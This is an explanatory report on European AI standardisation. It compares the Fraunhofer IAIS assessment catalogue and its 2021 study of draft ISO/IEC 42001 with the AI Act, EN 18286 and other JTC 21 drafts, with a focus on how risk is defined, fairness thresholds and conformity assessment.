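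**Shared authors** are hard to identify because JTC 21's membership is secret. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports experts in standardisation, names the fellows involved in some drafts. Its page on part 2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists Patrick Bezombes and Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi, and for part 4 it lists Bezombes, Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug and Enrico Panai. None of them is among the catalogue's ten authors, but StandICT.eu names only its own fellows, so others may well have taken part.

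The AI Assessment Catalogue lists a Daniel Becker at the institute among its authors. He is probably the Daniel Becker who co-wrote DIN SPEC 92006, which would give the institute at least two of that specification's 25 authors. The catalogue's author list adds no information about the European drafts.

Input from other people is documented. In StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework*, a fellow reported contributing to the working draft sent to national experts on 12 November 2024, with comments due by 10 December. A similar statement from the institute, naming a draft and a date, would be good evidence of its input, but none is publicly known.

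The resemblance between the catalogue and the European drafts could come from older sources. Poretschkin and colleagues state that they adapted their six dimensions from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The recitals of the AI Act refer to the same guidelines, and the European drafts implement the Act. Shared headings such as transparency or human oversight would therefore be likely even if nobody in JTC 21 had read the catalogue.

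The Commission's proposal for the AI Act also had some influence on the catalogue. The German edition appeared in July 2021, three months after the proposal, and its authors designed it to help developers prepare the technical documentation that the proposal required. Where the catalogue and the drafts agree, its authors may simply have anticipated the law correctly.

Resemblance would be stronger evidence of influence if it involved the catalogue's unusual features. Five of the six dimensions, for example, have a risk area called "control of dynamics" for changes over time, and the protection rating allows assessors to skip whole dimensions. Neither feature appears in the contents lists of prEN 18228 or of parts 1 and 3 of the framework. Staff from the institute could still have influenced individual sentences through the German mirror committee, but the public texts show no sign of this.

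### The dispute over detail and thresholds

Both the catalogue and prEN 18228 leave the numbers to whoever applies them, which is part of a wider disagreement about how detailed standards should be. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, objects to over-detailed European standards. Caution is reasonable because a precise rule can be wrong for many of the products it covers and is slow to change once it has legal effect. Susanne Kuch of the accreditation body DAkkS identified a different problem, the shortage of sound test methods. Without them, nobody could reliably measure the numbers in a detailed standard, and assessors would have little to check under a vague one.

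One proposed compromise combines general standards for the process with separate thresholds for each sector. For example, the first German standardisation roadmap, which Poretschkin and colleagues cite, recommended that machine translation reach a BLEU score of at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Setting a threshold for fairness is harder because there are several competing ways to measure it, and experts would first have to agree on one.

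The catalogue is close to the process half of this compromise. It is more concrete than the public parts of prEN 18228 because it lists established metrics and possible measures for each risk area. But it has no sector thresholds, and the emotion recognition study shows how that can be a problem. The researchers could choose 60% as their minimum and make an exception for older people, and another team could have failed the same system by choosing 70%.

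JTC 21 has considered something similar for accuracy and robustness. In 2025, when part 2 of the framework still covered these subjects, the abstract published by DIN described general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields. The abstract of the new part 4 does not mention such a method, so it is unclear whether providers will get one, receive fixed thresholds or have to set their own.

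## Management systems and product tests: the study of the draft ISO/IEC 42001

Management system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes, and they normally let a company choose its own thresholds. An auditor who certifies a management system checks how the company works. A product test measures what a product does, so a company can pass the audit even if one of its products fails the test.

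An imaginary company sells software for shortlisting job applicants. It has an AI policy, trained staff and a manager responsible for fairness. Its rules allow the shortlisting rates for qualified men and women to differ by up to 25 percentage points, and every year it measures the difference and reports it to the board. An auditor finds that the company follows its own rules and certifies the management system. A tester then runs the software on applications from people known to be qualified, and it shortlists 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The gap of 20 points is within the company's limit but far above the tester's limit of 5, so the product fails. A good auditor might question such a generous limit, but a management system standard contains no figure to compare it with.

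Testing alone is not enough either. A system that passes today can get worse after an update or when its input data no longer resemble its training data, and a company without effective procedures may not notice.

### The institute's comparison of four documents

In October 2021 the institute published *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Mock, Anna Schmitz, Linara Adilova, Daniel Becker, A.B. Cremers and Maximilian Poretschkin. The study examined the working draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that SC 42 was then writing, to assess how far a management system can help to make AI trustworthy.

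Microsoft commissioned and funded the study, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *AI Management Systems promote Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The sponsorship matters when the study is favourable to the draft, because a company that sells AI services worldwide would probably benefit if one international standard also satisfied EU law.

The draft was not public, but the institute could read it as a member of the German mirror committee for SC 42. This membership is not evidence that the institute helped write the draft. According to the press release, the institute also led the group on quality, conformity assessment and certification for the first German standardisation roadmap, and its director, Stefan Wrobel, sat on the government's coordination group for AI standardisation.

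The study compared the draft with three documents:

- the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (2020), a self-assessment list by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI
- the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021
- AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services that the German security authority BSI published in February 2021

Mock and colleagues set out the matching passages side by side in 13 tables. Four cover the organisation: risk management, resources, accountability and data governance. The other nine cover technical subjects, arranged by the six dimensions of the institute's own AI Assessment Catalogue, with additional tables for trade-offs and for monitoring products already on the market. The study compared only texts, so it could not show whether companies that followed the draft would build better systems.

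### What the draft covered

The main part of the draft required a company to identify everyone with a stake in its AI systems, set objectives, assess the risks, choose a measure against each risk, provide competent staff and carry out regular audits. An annex listed recommended measures, called controls, such as setting release criteria before a system goes into use.

The draft was strongest on management. It went into much more detail than the other three documents on who is responsible for what, including when a company builds its product from other companies' data or AI services. It also covered the risk management steps in the proposed Article 9 well, although it gave no more guidance than the Commission did on how to carry them out.

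The draft left most decisions about technical quality to the company, which had to choose its own metrics, target values and release criteria. AIC4 was more concrete. It required developers to address overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones, and to validate models on a specially prepared "golden" dataset. The Commission's proposal required tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. But neither AIC4, the proposal nor the expert group prescribed actual target values.

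Mock and colleagues concluded that the draft was sufficient to cover the technical dimensions of trustworthy AI while leaving companies flexibility. "Cover" has a weak meaning here. A draft covers fairness if it includes fairness among the objectives a company should consider, and the imaginary recruitment company would have considered it.

### Two definitions of risk

The study's most important finding is that "risk" had a broader meaning in the draft than in the Commission's proposal. The draft defined it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and can affect anyone, including the company itself. The Commission's proposal focused on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The final AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

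Mock and colleagues used a deliberately exaggerated example to show why this matters. A provider that aims to maximise profit finds that its system might discriminate against users, who could then claim compensation. It calculates that paying them would cost less than repairing the system, so it sets up a budget for discrimination cases. The provider has successfully managed the risk to its profit, but people still suffer the discrimination that the Commission wanted to prevent. Companies with different goals can therefore follow the same steps and reach opposite results.

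The draft partly dealt with this problem by recommending an "impact assessment" of effects on individuals and society, including privacy, fairness, health and the environment. Companies were to make it part of their risk management, but the draft left open whether to carry it out within the risk assessment or separately. According to the study, this combination was a suitable framework for meeting the future law, although the expert group's list also included fundamental rights, democracy, and people's work and skills.

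### The gaps and the published standard

Mock and colleagues found gaps besides the definition of risk. The draft did not formally describe the quality management system that the proposed Act required. Its technical content was only in the recommended controls, and certification bodies would still have to turn these into a certification scheme, which sets the rules for who audits a company and how. The researchers also recommended that management system standards cover data protection very explicitly, because it would be important for certifying AI.

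ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. The table compares it with the draft that the institute had studied.

| Gap in the 2021 draft | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment only among the controls, with an unclear link to risk assessment | Closed: it is now a requirement, and its results feed into the risk assessment |
| Technical subjects only in recommended controls | Partly closed: a company must check its measures against the list of controls and justify leaving any out |
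| Data protection not explicit enough | Partly closed: an annex refers to ISO/IEC 27701, the standard for privacy management |
| No certification scheme | Addressed separately: ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets rules for certification bodies |
| Risk defined as the effect of uncertainty | Still open |
| No quality management system as required by the Act | Still open |

No public record links these changes to the study. The draft already included the impact assessment in some form, and it went through two more years of international comments after the study.

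### Why the Commission wanted a different standard

According to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024 that the international standard did not entirely match the Act as adopted. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard helps a company set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system in the Act. The Commission therefore requested a new standard.

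ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ most clearly in how they define risk. A company can comply with ISO/IEC 42001 while treating lost sales or a missed opportunity as its main AI risks. It must also assess the impact on people, but it can decide for itself how much harm is acceptable. The Act requires providers to reduce risks to people whether or not this serves their business goals.

ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in that it applies to an organisation and can cover all its work with AI, including systems it only uses. The Act follows EU product safety law, so its requirements apply to each high-risk system that a provider puts on the market. A certificate for the whole organisation does not show that a particular system meets the Act's requirements.

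The third difference is how binding the details are. A voluntary standard can recommend good practice and let companies choose what suits them. An authority enforcing the Act needs requirements it can check, which is why the Commission's standardisation request calls for objectively verifiable criteria. An inspector has little to enforce if a company has given a plausible reason for leaving out a control.

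Mock and colleagues had noticed all three differences in 2021 but considered them less serious. They saw the freedom to choose controls as useful flexibility. They wrote that a certified management system helps but cannot by itself establish that a product is trustworthy. They briefly presented the institute's own catalogue as an example of the more detailed assessment needed.

The study also assessed the draft more favourably on quality management than the Commission later did. It concluded that a company following the draft would meet the AI-specific requirements for a quality management system in the proposed Act, even though the draft did not formally describe such a system. The study is therefore unlikely to have led to the Commission's decision, especially since anyone who compared the two texts could see the differences.

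### EN 18286, the European alternative

In the version of the European standard EN 18286 that CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in October 2025, quality means compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company measures its success against objectives that it has largely set itself.

The October 2025 version follows a product from the first idea to its use by customers. Providers must:

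- identify the legal requirements and plan how to meet them
- assign responsibilities and provide trained staff
- control design, testing, data and technical documentation
- manage suppliers and changes to the system
- monitor products on the market and report serious incidents

One annex of the European text describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights, a subject the 2021 study had found missing from the international draft's impact assessment. The European text also defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks the rules or causes harm, and does not limit complaints to customers.

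Companies can add the new requirements to a management system they already have, such as the ISO 13485 system that medical device manufacturers commonly use. Another annex shows which clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse part of its work.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July with the sentence "This standard changes everything". The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

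EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and leaves most technical detail to the other requested standards. In the October 2025 version, the clause on data management took up less than a page. An annex explained how the standard works with the other harmonised standards but made none of them compulsory. The imaginary recruitment company would have to do more under EN 18286 than under ISO/IEC 42001, because its fairness check would have to serve the Act's requirements as well as the company's own policy. As a quality management standard, however, EN 18286 sets no maximum gap between men and women.

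### Conformity assessment and what remains to be tested

The Act's procedure combines the two kinds of check. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, providers themselves verify that their quality management system meets Article 17 and examine the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the product requirements. EN 18286 now supports the first check, but the standards for most of the product requirements are unfinished, so providers have to justify their own choice of tests and limits.

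Two drafts deal with the assessment itself. JTC 21's prEN 18285 is intended to provide a European framework for the conformity assessment of AI. ISO/IEC DIS 42007, a Draft International Standard and therefore at a late stage of the work, gives guidance to organisations that design assessment schemes for AI systems. JTC 21 has already published a technical report on the subject, CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024, which Portail Qualité lists, but a technical report sets no requirements.

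A scheme can specify who carries out an assessment, what evidence they need and how they reach a decision, but it still needs tests that suit the product. For the recruitment software, someone has to choose the applications to test it on, decide how to measure fairness and set the largest acceptable gap.

Testing is also difficult because many companies buy part of their AI system as a cloud service. The supplier may not let them or an assessor examine the model, and may update it frequently. In 2021, Mock and colleagues found no agreement on how long a test result stays valid for such a system, or on which changes should lead to a new test. The October 2025 version of EN 18286 has a clause on managing changes, but a provider also needs a technical test to check whether an update has made its product less accurate or less fair.
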